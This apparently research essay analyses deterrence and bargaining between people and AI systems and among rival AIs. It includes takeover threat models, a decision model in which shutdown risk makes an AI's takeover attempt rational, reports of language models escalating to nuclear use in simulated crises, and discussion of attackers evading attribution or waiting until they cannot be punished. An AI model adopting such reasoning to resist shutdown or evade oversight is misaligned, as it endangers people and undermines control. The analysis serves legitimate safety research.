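Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's conditions are especially likely to hold between people and AI systems with human-level power, strategic reasoning and conflicting goals. Each side would struggle to estimate its chances of winning a war because benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory, no such war has ever been fought, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. People who think of AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at 100% and so see nothing to negotiate.

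AI is also likely to keep getting stronger, sometimes in sudden jumps. That gives people a reason to attack early, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and it gives AI systems a reason to strike before people do. Goldstein notes Fearon's later argument that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps are the greater danger. Some things people and AI would negotiate over, such as an off-switch or a right to self-improvement, would change who is stronger.

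*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models how much an off-switch might matter. An AI earns one unit of reward per step and values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. If people never shut it down, its future is worth 100 units. A 1% chance of shutdown at each step cuts that to about 50. Taking control would secure 99 units, minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover, so it should attempt one unless that loss is above about 49 units. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If instead a failed attempt led to shutdown and there were no other losses, the AI would need at least about a 51% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

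Goldstein's third cause of war affects how far a war spreads. Enemies often limit their fighting at what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, limits that each side recognises and expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or a ban on gas. In Goldstein's example, limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1, but each will choose total war if it expects the other to. Such limits may be harder to find between people and AI systems, because AI systems may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return for the same restraint, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

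The most serious objection is that the argument covers a limited range of cases. Goldstein leaves out systems far stronger than people because he thinks they would need to bargain with us no more than we need to bargain with ants. In a fast takeoff, AI might stay at human-level power for only a few weeks, which is too short to found a state in Antarctica. His analysis is more useful for a slow takeoff, or for one that people have deliberately capped.

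### Rights that make trade pay

Goldstein also suggests making peace more valuable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could do this by giving AI systems economic rights. These are the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people, according to a podcast interview with Salib (AXRP, *44*, 2025). In an earlier abstract of the article, Goldstein (2024) says such rights would allow many small, mutually beneficial deals over a long period, and compares the effect to how trade promotes peace between states.

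In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1, while attacking a side that holds back is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then gains by attacking if the other holds back (5 instead of 3) and if the other attacks (1 instead of 0). If trade raises the value of peace to 6, each side does better to hold back as long as the other does too. A side should still attack if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

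The main difficulty is whether people will have anything to sell that an AI wants. The principle of comparative advantage holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, because it frees time for the work they do best. Salib discusses concerns about this principle on AXRP. The principle implies that an AI does better by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but it could also take the land and electricity they use, which might be worth more to it than their labour. In the first row of the table, trade that raised N from 40 to 70 would lift the attack threshold from 14% to 57%. If AI later became so capable that human work added nothing, the threshold would fall back to 14%.

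*Against Coercion* (2026), which makes a similar proposal, argues that a superintelligence would stay loyal once it had its rights because they would also protect it from other AI systems, and it would want to keep them. This reason holds only while there are several AI systems and each has something to fear from the rest, since a system that could defeat all the others would not need the protection.

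Some experts also worry that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that legal systems constantly settle conflicts between rights, and that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them. This addresses the legal objection, but in Saklakov's model even a small risk of lawful shutdown gives the AI a strong reason to resist.

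### Language models in simulated crises

These arguments assume that actors weigh gains against losses consistently. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated conflicts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models chose from 27 preset actions over a 14-day crisis. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the timing.

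In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, six for each pair of different models and one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and then simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intended action, which could be a lie.

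In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of threats and other nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. This refusal to concede is a bad sign for bargaining, which requires actors to settle for less than they want.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It mostly held back when there was no deadline and lost all four of those games against other models, but it won six of the eight games that had one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war. This is roughly what the attack threshold predicts, because holding back just before a deadline means certain defeat, which makes N very low. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate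 the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

Some of the other aggression may come from the set-up. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, but their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the simulation randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one.

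*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

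The format seems to matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its matches in Payne's games. These are different versions of the model, and a long game offers more chances to escalate, but restraint on a single question is weak evidence of restraint in a contest.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An agent with settled beliefs and values should switch only when two options are almost equally good. Some of the variation comes from the test itself, since Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that made the models' answers partly random. They also had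 no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether people would have been more consistent.

They tested something close to a fall in N by adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. The choice of country had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

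A rival with such unstable behaviour would be hard to deter because nobody could know what penalty would be enough. But these models were playing or advising heads of state and had no goals of their own at stake. Developers may train later systems to pursue goals over long periods, and those systems could be much more consistent about when an attack is worth the risk.

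## How more rivals could raise the cost of an attack

An attack is less attractive when the consequences of failure are worse, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that they might be worse in a world with more AI systems. They write that a failed attack on one target "could lead to sanctions from more parties". With ten systems, the eight not involved in the attack might join the intended victim in retaliating against the attacker or ending trade with it.

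They call this plausible but discuss it in just one sentence. Their formal model of many systems omits the effect by assuming, for simplicity, that a failed attack is worth the same to the attacker however many rivals survive. The model's result that more systems favour defence therefore doesn't depend on this effect.

There is a proof of a similar effect for civilisations in space. The "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, holds that a civilisation that detects another should strike it at once. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of this choice and reports that one of them, by Ou (2026), proves that a striker's payoff falls as more third parties might see the strike. The proof ignores time, so it does not cover how long those third parties take to respond.

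### Punishment after a successful attack

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sentence is about failed attacks, but extra actors may matter even more when an attack succeeds, because only they are left to punish the attacker.

Suppose holding back is worth 40 to an AI system, disabling one rival is worth 60, and a failed attempt is worth 30. If its chance of success is 90%, attacking is worth 57 on average, which is 17 more than holding back. If the other rivals punish only failed attacks, the attacker is penalized one time in ten, so the penalty has to be above 170 to deter it. If they punish every attack, a penalty above 17 is enough.

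Punishing success therefore matters most against an attacker that is confident of succeeding, and a penalty for failure hardly deters such an attacker. An attacker could still escape punishment by disabling all its rivals at once.

### The expected sanction

A simple formula gives the average penalty that an attacker should expect from third parties:

Expected sanction = chance that they identify the attacker × sum over third parties of (chance that each acts × harm it does)

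If the chance of identification is 0.5, each third party acts with probability 0.4, and each does 10 units of harm, then each third party adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 units to the expected sanction, and five add 10. In the example above, nine third parties would be enough to deter the attacker if they punished every attack, but it would take more than 85 if they punished only failed attacks.

The expected sanction rises in a straight line like this only under some strong assumptions:

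- The chance of identifying the attacker stays the same as the number of actors grows.
- Each third party is as likely to act in a large group as in a small one.
- Each sanction does as much harm alongside others as it would do alone.
- The attacker cares only about the average penalty.

The last assumption fails if a single act of retaliation would destroy the attacker, because a second one then adds nothing. Deterrence then depends on the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) calculates this chance for a civilisation that attacks another and might face retaliation from both its victim and other civilisations. With the numbers above, if five third parties investigate separately, each has a 20% chance of punishing the attacker, which escapes all of them 33% of the time. If they all rely on the same evidence, either all of them know who did it or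 none do, and the attacker escapes 54% of the time. The expected sanction is 10 in both cases. With shared evidence, the chance of escape never falls below 50%, however many third parties there are.

The assumption that each sanction adds its own harm also fails when third parties act as a bloc. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a coalition retaliates with probability R. The attacker gains B if the coalition does not retaliate and loses C if it does, so an attack is worth (1 − R)B − RC on average. This is positive whenever R is below B / (B + C). If the attacker stands to gain 20 or lose 10, the coalition has to retaliate more than two-thirds of the time to deter it. A new member helps only if it makes retaliation more likely or more painful.

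### Observers and suspects

Extra actors can help identify an attacker because they can notice things that the victim misses. For example, the computer worm Stuxnet made centrifuges malfunction at an Iranian nuclear facility for more than a year. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually found the worm, which was infecting computers all over the world.

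If each outside observer has a 10% chance of finding proof of who was responsible, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five observers and 65% with ten. The finder also has to share the proof, and the others have to believe it. They may not if the finder is a rival of the accused or a suspect itself.

But each extra actor is also another suspect. In a world with three actors, the only third party can identify the attacker by elimination, since it knows it is innocent and the target is unlikely to have attacked itself. In a world with seven actors, each of the five third parties has five suspects. If they had no other evidence and chose whom to punish at random, each would pick the attacker one time in five. The expected sanction would be 5 × 0.4 × 10 × 1/5 = 4, the same as in the three-actor world. Each new actor adds one punisher and one suspect, and the two effects cancel out.

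Third parties would usually have some evidence, but the same clue proves less when there are more suspects. Suppose all the suspects seem equally likely to be guilty until investigators find a piece of code that is nine times as likely to turn up if A is guilty as if any particular other suspect is. A is then 90% likely to be guilty if there are two suspects, but only 50% likely if there are ten. A third party that wanted to be 75% sure before punishing anyone would punish A in the first case but not the second.

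### Hiding behind other suspects

Baliga and colleagues model this problem with one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike. The defender sees an imperfect signal of what happened and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It can miss an attack, see one that never took place, or blame the wrong party.

In this model, the risk of retaliation deters an actor only to the extent that attacking increases it. If others would blame the actor 10% of the time even when nothing had happened, and 50% of the time when it had attacked, attacking raises the chance of blame by 40 percentage points. With the earlier numbers, each third party then adds 1.6 to the expected sanction instead of 2.

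The main finding is that attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more often too. Adding a reckless actor would probably also make the more cautious ones attack more often. In an example from Wolitzky quoted by MIT News, a United States that always retaliated against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity to engage in cyberattacks."

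Attackers sometimes encourage such mistakes. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a convenient choice because it was already a leading suspect in any cyberattack. Investigators can also blame the wrong country when nobody has framed it. In 1998 the United States attributed a series of intrusions into military networks to Iraq, when three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

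Better detection does not always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran may face attacks from Israel or Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first Iran misses a third of the attacks from each country. It correctly identifies the other Israeli attacks, but it identifies only a third of Saudi attacks and mistakes the remaining third for Israeli ones. Iran is 76% sure of the attacker when an attack looks Israeli and certain when it looks Saudi, so it retaliates in both cases, which deters some attacks.

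Now suppose that Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Iran's confidence that a Saudi-looking attack is really Saudi falls below 75%, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. The Saudis respond by attacking whenever they can. Some of their attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is really Israeli also falls below 75%. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity.

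In the same model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute to the right attacker. This gives AI actors a reason to invest in identifying attackers as well as detecting attacks.

It is unclear whether AI will make attribution easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI might improve attribution because it can process large amounts of complex information. But attribution could become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools, or if an AI can imitate another attacker's style. The first problem seems especially serious with open-weight models. If five rivals all run copies of the same model, tracing an attack to that model implicates all five.

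### The attacker's dilemma

Once an intruder is inside a computer system, it has to avoid leaving a trace at any step, because the defender needs to notice only one. This is called the *attacker's dilemma*, and it reverses the common saying in computer security that an attacker needs to find only one way in while a defender has to guard them all. The security writer Richard Bejtlich made this point in 2009 and added that bigger incidents are more likely to attract attention. If each step of an attack has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of discovery is 18% for an attack with ten steps and 87% for one with a hundred.

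The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied what they called a *covert adversary*, a participant in a joint computation that is willing to cheat but doesn't want the others to catch it. Their methods leave cheating possible but guarantee that the honest participants will catch it with at least a certain probability, the *deterrence factor*. The deterrence factor needed depends on the stakes, by the same calculation as for the coalition. An adversary that would gain 20 by cheating undetected and lose 10 by getting caught should behave honestly if the deterrence factor is above two-thirds.

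An attack that permanently disabled an AI rival, including all its copies and backups, would probably be too large to keep entirely secret. Third parties also have more time to respond than the victim, which has to notice the attack before it succeeds. They can punish the attacker weeks later, as long as they can still reach it.

The main weakness of this argument is that outsiders may notice a large attack without being able to tell who carried it out. An attack with a hundred steps gives the attacker a hundred chances to make a mistake, but also many chances to plant false clues. An attacker could also eliminate a rival in a single step, for instance by persuading the rival's owners to shut it down, and outsiders might never know that an attack had happened.

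### Third parties that the attacker cannot see

An attacker may not know how many third parties there are. Dam argues that no agent can be sure its list of nearby agents is complete, and gives open networks of autonomous agents as an example. A secret AI project would create the same uncertainty for states.

In one of Dam's examples, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack it repeatedly. If nobody else is there, the agent survives for an average of 2.63 steps out of three by striking first and 1.91 by doing nothing. But if unseen agents may be there, Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain better in expectation only while the agent puts the chance of any of them acting at 44.5% or less. With two hundred later steps, the limit falls to 3.9%, because an unseen agent has much longer to make a difference.

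Above the limit, the agent may still do better to strike, depending on what it believes about the unseen agents, since one of them might help the striker or attack the neighbour itself. Dam describes a case in which a strike protects the striker by attracting attention. The strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it first. A strong enemy, which can attack only once, sees that the striker may already be gone and attacks someone else. The striker survives for an average of 4.87 steps out of seven, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

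That result holds only for a narrow range of values. The strong enemy values attacking the author at 0.891 if the weak enemy stays away and at 0.803 if it doesn't, and its best alternative target is worth 0.847, which falls between the two. If the alternative were worth 0.75, the strong enemy would attack the author in both cases. In most situations, attracting more enemies' attention is surely bad for an attacker.

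### When trade sanctions hurt

Even if everyone knows who the attacker is, sanctions deter it only if they take away something it values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that losing access to trade does little harm to an attacker that has little to gain from trading. They expect the gains from trade to be larger when AI systems differ more, because each system is then more likely to have a comparative advantage in producing something.

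The effect of additional third parties on the cost of an attack depends on what they sell. Suppose the attacker needs computer chips. If five third parties can each supply all the chips it needs, an embargo harms the attacker only if all five join, because any one of them could keep it fully supplied. If each of the five instead makes a different part and the attacker needs every part, a single refusal to sell is enough to cut off its supply.

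The table gives the expected sanction in each case if the probability of identification is still 0.5, each third party still has a 0.4 probability of deciding to act, and the third parties decide independently.

| What third parties can do | One third party | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does separate harm | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Each supplies a different essential part | 2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Each can supply everything | 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

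If suppliers are interchangeable, adding third parties makes the embargo almost worthless. The real effect would be less extreme, because the last supplier would probably raise its prices and might not have enough chips for the attacker. The suppliers might also agree to act together instead of deciding independently. Even so, the effect is in the opposite direction from what the central claim predicts. More actors make trade sanctions stronger only if the newcomers offer something the attacker cannot get elsewhere.

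Armed retaliation doesn't have this problem, since a third party that stays out of the fighting does not undo the damage done by one that joins in. But actors may be less likely to use a harsh sanction when a mild one is available. Baliga and colleagues find that giving a defender a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may choose it over the stronger one. In the running example, suppose that when each third party knows who attacked, it used to retaliate with force 40% of the time and now always imposes a trade sanction that does 3 units of harm. Its contribution to the expected sanction would fall from 2 to 1.5. Adding a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence in their model, though the model leaves out some of the dangers of relying on such weapons.

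### Attackers beyond the reach of punishment

Some attackers might have little to fear from any sanction. An AI system that ran its own mines, factories and power stations would lose almost nothing in an embargo. It might also keep copies of itself and spare equipment underground or in space, where its rivals could not find them, so that retaliation would never completely destroy it. The less it cared about anything except its own survival and goals, the less it would mind losing the assets that its rivals could reach.

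States can deter each other because governments usually find even partial destruction unacceptable. Korhonen cites an assumption that the ability to hit ten American cities would be enough to deter the United States, and calculates that even the ten largest hold only 24.5 million people, less than a tenth of the population. An AI system might see losing a tenth of its data centres as a modest loss in return for removing a rival, particularly if it also captured the rival's data centres.

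Rapid growth makes the damage easier to repair. If an attacker's resources double every month, a strike that destroys half of them sets it back by one month. Delay also helps the attacker. A sanction that destroys 10 units takes 10% from an attacker with 100 units. If the third parties take three months to agree on it, the attacker has 800 units and loses about 1%.

But a fast-growing attacker has more to lose from a sanction that stops its growth. If it depends on others for chips or electricity, a three-month embargo leaves it with 100 units instead of 800. Growth protects an attacker from such sanctions only if it can grow without outside help.

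An agent also cannot count on staying hidden. Dam points out that anything it could use to act takes up space and gives off some heat, so others can in principle detect it, although they may fail to. If third parties hide their own copies and weapons, an attacker cannot be sure that it has disabled everyone who might retaliate.

These objections apply much more to superintelligence than to the systems that come before it. An AI of roughly human ability would probably still run in data centres that people own and maintain, on chips that it could not make itself. The companies and states that use such systems also have employees, customers and territory that others can reach, so sanctions could hurt both the AI and its users. Third parties might be able to reach even a superintelligent attacker if they were superintelligent too, since they would be better at finding hidden assets and building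 weapons to destroy them. The greatest danger comes from an attacker far ahead of everyone else.

However, the period when others could still punish an attacker may be short. In a takeoff of a few weeks, third parties might not have time to identify an attacker and agree on a response before it became self-sufficient. An AI system could also behave well until nobody could punish it. Waiting would risk letting a rival reach that point first, but if the system did wait, the threat of sanctions would only have postponed its attack. An enforceable agreement not to build superintelligence would keep the actors vulnerable to punishment for longer.

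## Whether third parties would punish the attacker

The expected sanction grows steadily with the number of third parties only if each one is as likely to act in a large group as in a small one, which is doubtful. A third party that punishes an attacker loses trade, spends weapons or risks retaliation. The main benefit, stronger deterrence, goes to everyone, including those who did nothing. Each third party may therefore leave the punishment to others.

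### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models situations in which one volunteer is enough to provide something everybody wants. Suppose N third parties decide simultaneously whether to punish an attacker. If at least one of them does, they all gain b. Each one that punishes also loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody punishes, they all get nothing.

A lone third party would punish, because b − c is more than zero. When there are several, each would rather stay out if somebody else is going to act, and would rather act if nobody else will. The game has one equilibrium in which all of them follow the same strategy, and in it each stays out with some probability q. Acting is worth b − c. Staying out is worth b multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other N − 1 acts. A third party will leave its choice to chance only if the two are equal:

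b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N stay out is q^N, which is

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when punishing costs a fifth of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.2.

| Third parties | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts | Expected number of punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.60 |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 1.66 |
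| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.64 |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%, and the expected number of punishers stays near 1.6. If the third parties identify the attacker half the time and each punisher does 10 units of harm, the expected sanction is about 8 whether there are two third parties or ten. Deterring the attacker in the earlier example required an expected sanction above 17. Nine third parties could supply that in the earlier example, but no number of them could if they behave as in the volunteer's dilemma, because the expected sanction stays near 8.

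The third parties also do badly. Each has an average payoff of b − c, the same as if it always punished, so it gains nothing from there being others who could punish the attacker.

*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) points out that somebody is more likely to act when inaction would cause more damage. If b doubles, the chance that none of five third parties acts falls from 13% to 6%. Third parties therefore have a much stronger reason to respond to an attacker on course to dominate everyone than to one that seizes a single data centre. This also gives an attacker a reason to proceed in small steps, none of which seems worth punishing on its own.

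### When the equilibrium applies

The calculation assumes that the third parties are alike, that they decide at the same moment without consulting each other, and that one punisher is enough.

The equilibrium in which third parties randomise is implausible when they differ. Suppose there are two, and punishing costs one of them 20% of the benefit and the other 50%. Each is willing to randomise only if the other's probability of punishing leaves it indifferent between punishing and staying out. The low-cost party therefore punishes 50% of the time and the high-cost party 80% of the time. It seems far more likely that the low-cost party would simply punish the attacker. The game also has equilibria in which exactly one third party punishes for certain, and a large difference in strength or interest could make it clear to everyone which one should act. One powerful ally of the victim may therefore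 be a better deterrent than five equal third parties who are all waiting for each other to act.

If the third parties can watch each other, they also have to choose how long to wait, and each may wait in the hope that another will punish the attacker. Weesie (1994) analyses this version of the dilemma in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Waiting favours an attacker that is growing fast.

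Sometimes several third parties must act together to do the attacker serious harm. If it takes three, each has a reason to join only when it expects at least two others to join. Everyone might then punish, or nobody might, depending on what they expect of each other. Acting together can also reduce the harm to each punisher, because the attacker has to divide its retaliation among them. If that harm falls quickly enough as others join, a larger group can be more likely to respond than a small one.

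Reputation changes the incentives if a third party that stays out loses r in future trade or trust. The equilibrium condition then becomes q^(N−1) = (c − r)/b. With b = 10, c = 2 and r = 1, the chance that none of five third parties acts is 6% instead of 13%. If r is more than 2, they all punish. Economists have shown that a community of strangers can sustain cooperation through punishment alone if its members keep meeting indefinitely and care enough about the future.

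Concern for reputation may not be enough to make third parties punish an attacker during a takeoff. If the attacker is about to gain permanent control, there may be no later interactions in which a good reputation would help third parties. A third party that expects to become self-sufficient within months also has less to fear from losing its partners' trust.

Third parties could instead commit themselves before any attack, by signing a treaty or by building systems that retaliate automatically. Each would still prefer that someone else commit, so the same dilemma arises earlier. But at that point they have time to bargain over who does what, and a potential attacker can see the result before deciding whether to attack.

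AI systems that run on the same model might escape the dilemma in another way. If each knows that the others reason exactly as it does, it can choose the probability of acting that works best if they all use it. With five third parties and c/b = 0.2, each would then act 55% of the time instead of 33%, and the chance that nobody acts would fall from 13% to 2%. This requires the systems to know that they are alike and to treat their choices as linked, and ordinary game theory doesn't assume either.

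### Voting on a response

A binding vote removes most of the temptation to free-ride, because a member that votes against punishment must still bear its share of the burden if the vote passes. However, the vote may fail. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, an attack is worthwhile on average if the chance of a response is below B/(B + C), where B is the attacker's gain if there is no response and C is its loss if there is one. The chance of a response depends on how many votes the coalition requires.

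Suppose each member favours responding to a real attack with probability 0.6, and the members make up their minds independently. Suppose also that each wrongly favours responding 10% of the time when the accused has attacked nobody. The paper's formula then gives these results:

| Coalition and rule | Response to a real attack | Response to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, majority | 65% | 3% |
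| Nine members, majority | 73% | 0.1% |
| Nine members, unanimity | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Nine members, any one can trigger it | Over 99.9% | 61% |

The attacker in the earlier example is deterred only if the chance of a response is more than two-thirds. Under majority rule, the coalition of three falls just short of that threshold and the coalition of nine exceeds it. If the decision must be unanimous, expanding the coalition from three members to nine cuts the chance of a response from 22% to 1%.

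Under majority voting, a larger coalition is more likely to respond to an attack only if each member is more likely than not to favour a response. If each member's probability of favouring one is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance that the coalition responds is 35% with three members and 27% with nine, so adding equally reluctant members makes its threat less credible.

The assumption that members vote independently matters just as much. The paper concedes that it is highly unlikely to hold, since real allies share intelligence and influence each other. If members always voted the same way, the chance of a response would be 60% regardless of the coalition's size or voting rule. Real coalitions probably fall between these two extremes, so they gain less from majority voting and lose less from unanimity than the table suggests.

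The paper also simulates a coalition of four with seven ways of weighting the votes. Equal weights do best on average at telling real attacks from false alarms, and letting one member decide does worst. With equal weights, the coalition responds to 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, averaged over 13 sets of assumptions. The paper calls this majority rule, but it requires only two of the four votes. If each member independently favours responding with probability 0.6, the chance of a response is 82% when two votes are required and 48% when an actual majority of three is required. Responding to 12% of false alarms is frightening if the response is a nuclear strike, or an attack that permanently disables an innocent AI developer.

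The model leaves out strategic voting and assumes that the coalition carries out whatever it decides. Both simplifications are doubtful for AI actors. A member that depends on the attacker for chips may vote against a response it privately thinks is justified, or vote for it and then keep trading with the attacker.

### Experiments with human punishers

People punish much more than self-interest predicts. *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement* (Kamei, 2018) tested 144 students at the University of York. Two players each started with 25 points and could send 10 to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points sent. If both sent points, each ended with 45. If only one did, that player ended with 15 and the other with 55. One, two, four or ten third parties, each with 40 points, could then spend points to punish the players, and each point spent took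 three from the player being punished.

More than half of the third parties punished a player who had exploited a cooperator, and that share barely changed with the size of the group. They gained nothing by punishing, so purely selfish third parties would never have done it.

| Third parties | Share who punished an exploiter | Average points spent by each | Total points spent | Players who cooperated |
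|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 48% |
| 2 | 56% | 3.1 | 6.2 | 53% |
| 4 | 61% | 3.6 | 14.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 56% | 2.7 | 27.2 | 71% |

Individuals punished somewhat less in larger groups, but total punishment rose more than sixfold. With one third party, exploiting a cooperator still earned slightly more than cooperating. With four, exploiting earned only about 12 points, compared with 35 for cooperating. This supports the claim that more potential punishers leave an attacker worse off.

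Kamei ran a second experiment to find out why people free-rode so little. Forty-eight students guessed how much others would punish, and those who expected others to spend a point more on punishment spent roughly a point more themselves. Expecting others to punish seems to have made these students more willing to punish, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it is a reason to stay out. But people who enjoy punishing may simply assume that others do too.

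Large groups also punished cooperators. About one in six third parties spent points on doing so, and with ten third parties this halved a cooperating pair's earnings. When Kamei let groups of ten choose the penalty by median vote, none of the four groups punished cooperators, and all of them set a penalty high enough to make exploitation unprofitable. Four groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that voting, which can paralyse a coalition, can also keep it from punishing cooperators.

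Free-riding was stronger in a later experiment, reported in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) recruited 516 people in Britain and India for a similar game with one or three third parties. In one version, the three third parties could also pay to punish each other after seeing what the others had done.

In Britain, a lone third party spent an average of 3.9 points on punishing an exploiter. With three third parties, each spent about 2.4 points, or about 3.3 when they could punish each other. In 55% of cases, third parties who had punished an exploiter spent points to penalise another who had punished less. This penalty works like the loss of reputation r, and it changed the players' incentives. An exploiter could expect 76 points with one third party, 66 with three, and 58 with three who could punish each other. Cooperating with a cooperator was worth 70, 68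 and 64 points respectively. Exploitation was clearly the worse choice only in the last version, but the players did not cooperate significantly more often.

Third parties in India also penalised colleagues who had failed to punish an exploiter, but they punished less overall. Neither the size of the group nor the extra stage clearly affected how they treated the players, and exploiting a cooperator was still profitable. Kamei and colleagues suggest that people conform to the punishment norms around them, and that these norms are weaker in India. AI actors from different developers or countries might likewise disagree about whether a bystander has any duty to act.

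The experiments leave out most of what would make punishing an AI attacker dangerous. The third parties knew exactly who had done what, they chose how much to lose, and the players they punished could not retaliate. An attacker that has just disabled one rival might be able to disable a second, so a third party that drew its attention could lose everything.

### Sanctions, alliances and buck-passing among states

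States face more realistic risks than students in a laboratory, and the evidence about them is mixed. Early statistical studies found that economic sanctions succeeded less often when more countries cooperated. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2000 that the problem was enforcement, because countries agreed on sanctions and then gradually resumed trading with the target unless an international organisation held the coalition together. In 2009, however, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a newer dataset and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones.

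Neither finding measures deterrence directly. If the threat of sanctions deters an attack, states usually have nothing to punish, so the sanctions they impose tend to target governments that were willing to bear them. States may also save large coalitions for the hardest cases. Drezner's explanation still matters for AI, because selling chips or computing power to an isolated attacker could be very profitable, so somebody would need to monitor an embargo's members as well as its target.

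Defence pacts bear more directly on the question, since their members promise in advance to respond to an attack. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that states with allies pledged to defend them were less likely to become the target of a military dispute. In 2011 she and Jesse Johnson found the same over a longer period, and saw no sign that such pacts made their members more aggressive. But in 2015 Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers compared states before and after they formed alliances and found no consistent deterrent effect. For the period before nuclear weapons, they found some evidence that conflict increased after alliances formed.

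The disagreement is hard to settle because states often sign pacts when they already expect trouble, so a pact might reduce the danger and still be followed by more disputes than a quiet period without one. Likewise, if two AI developers or governments formed a defensive alliance because a third was pulling ahead, a later attack would not show that the alliance had increased the danger.

Without a firm commitment, states often leave a rival to stop an aggressor, which is called *buck-passing*. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in 1990 that this happens in multipolar systems when leaders believe defence has the advantage. In the 1930s, the powers threatened by Germany each hoped others would wear it down. Before 1914, leaders believed that attack had the advantage and that their states could not survive the loss of an ally, so they followed their allies into war.

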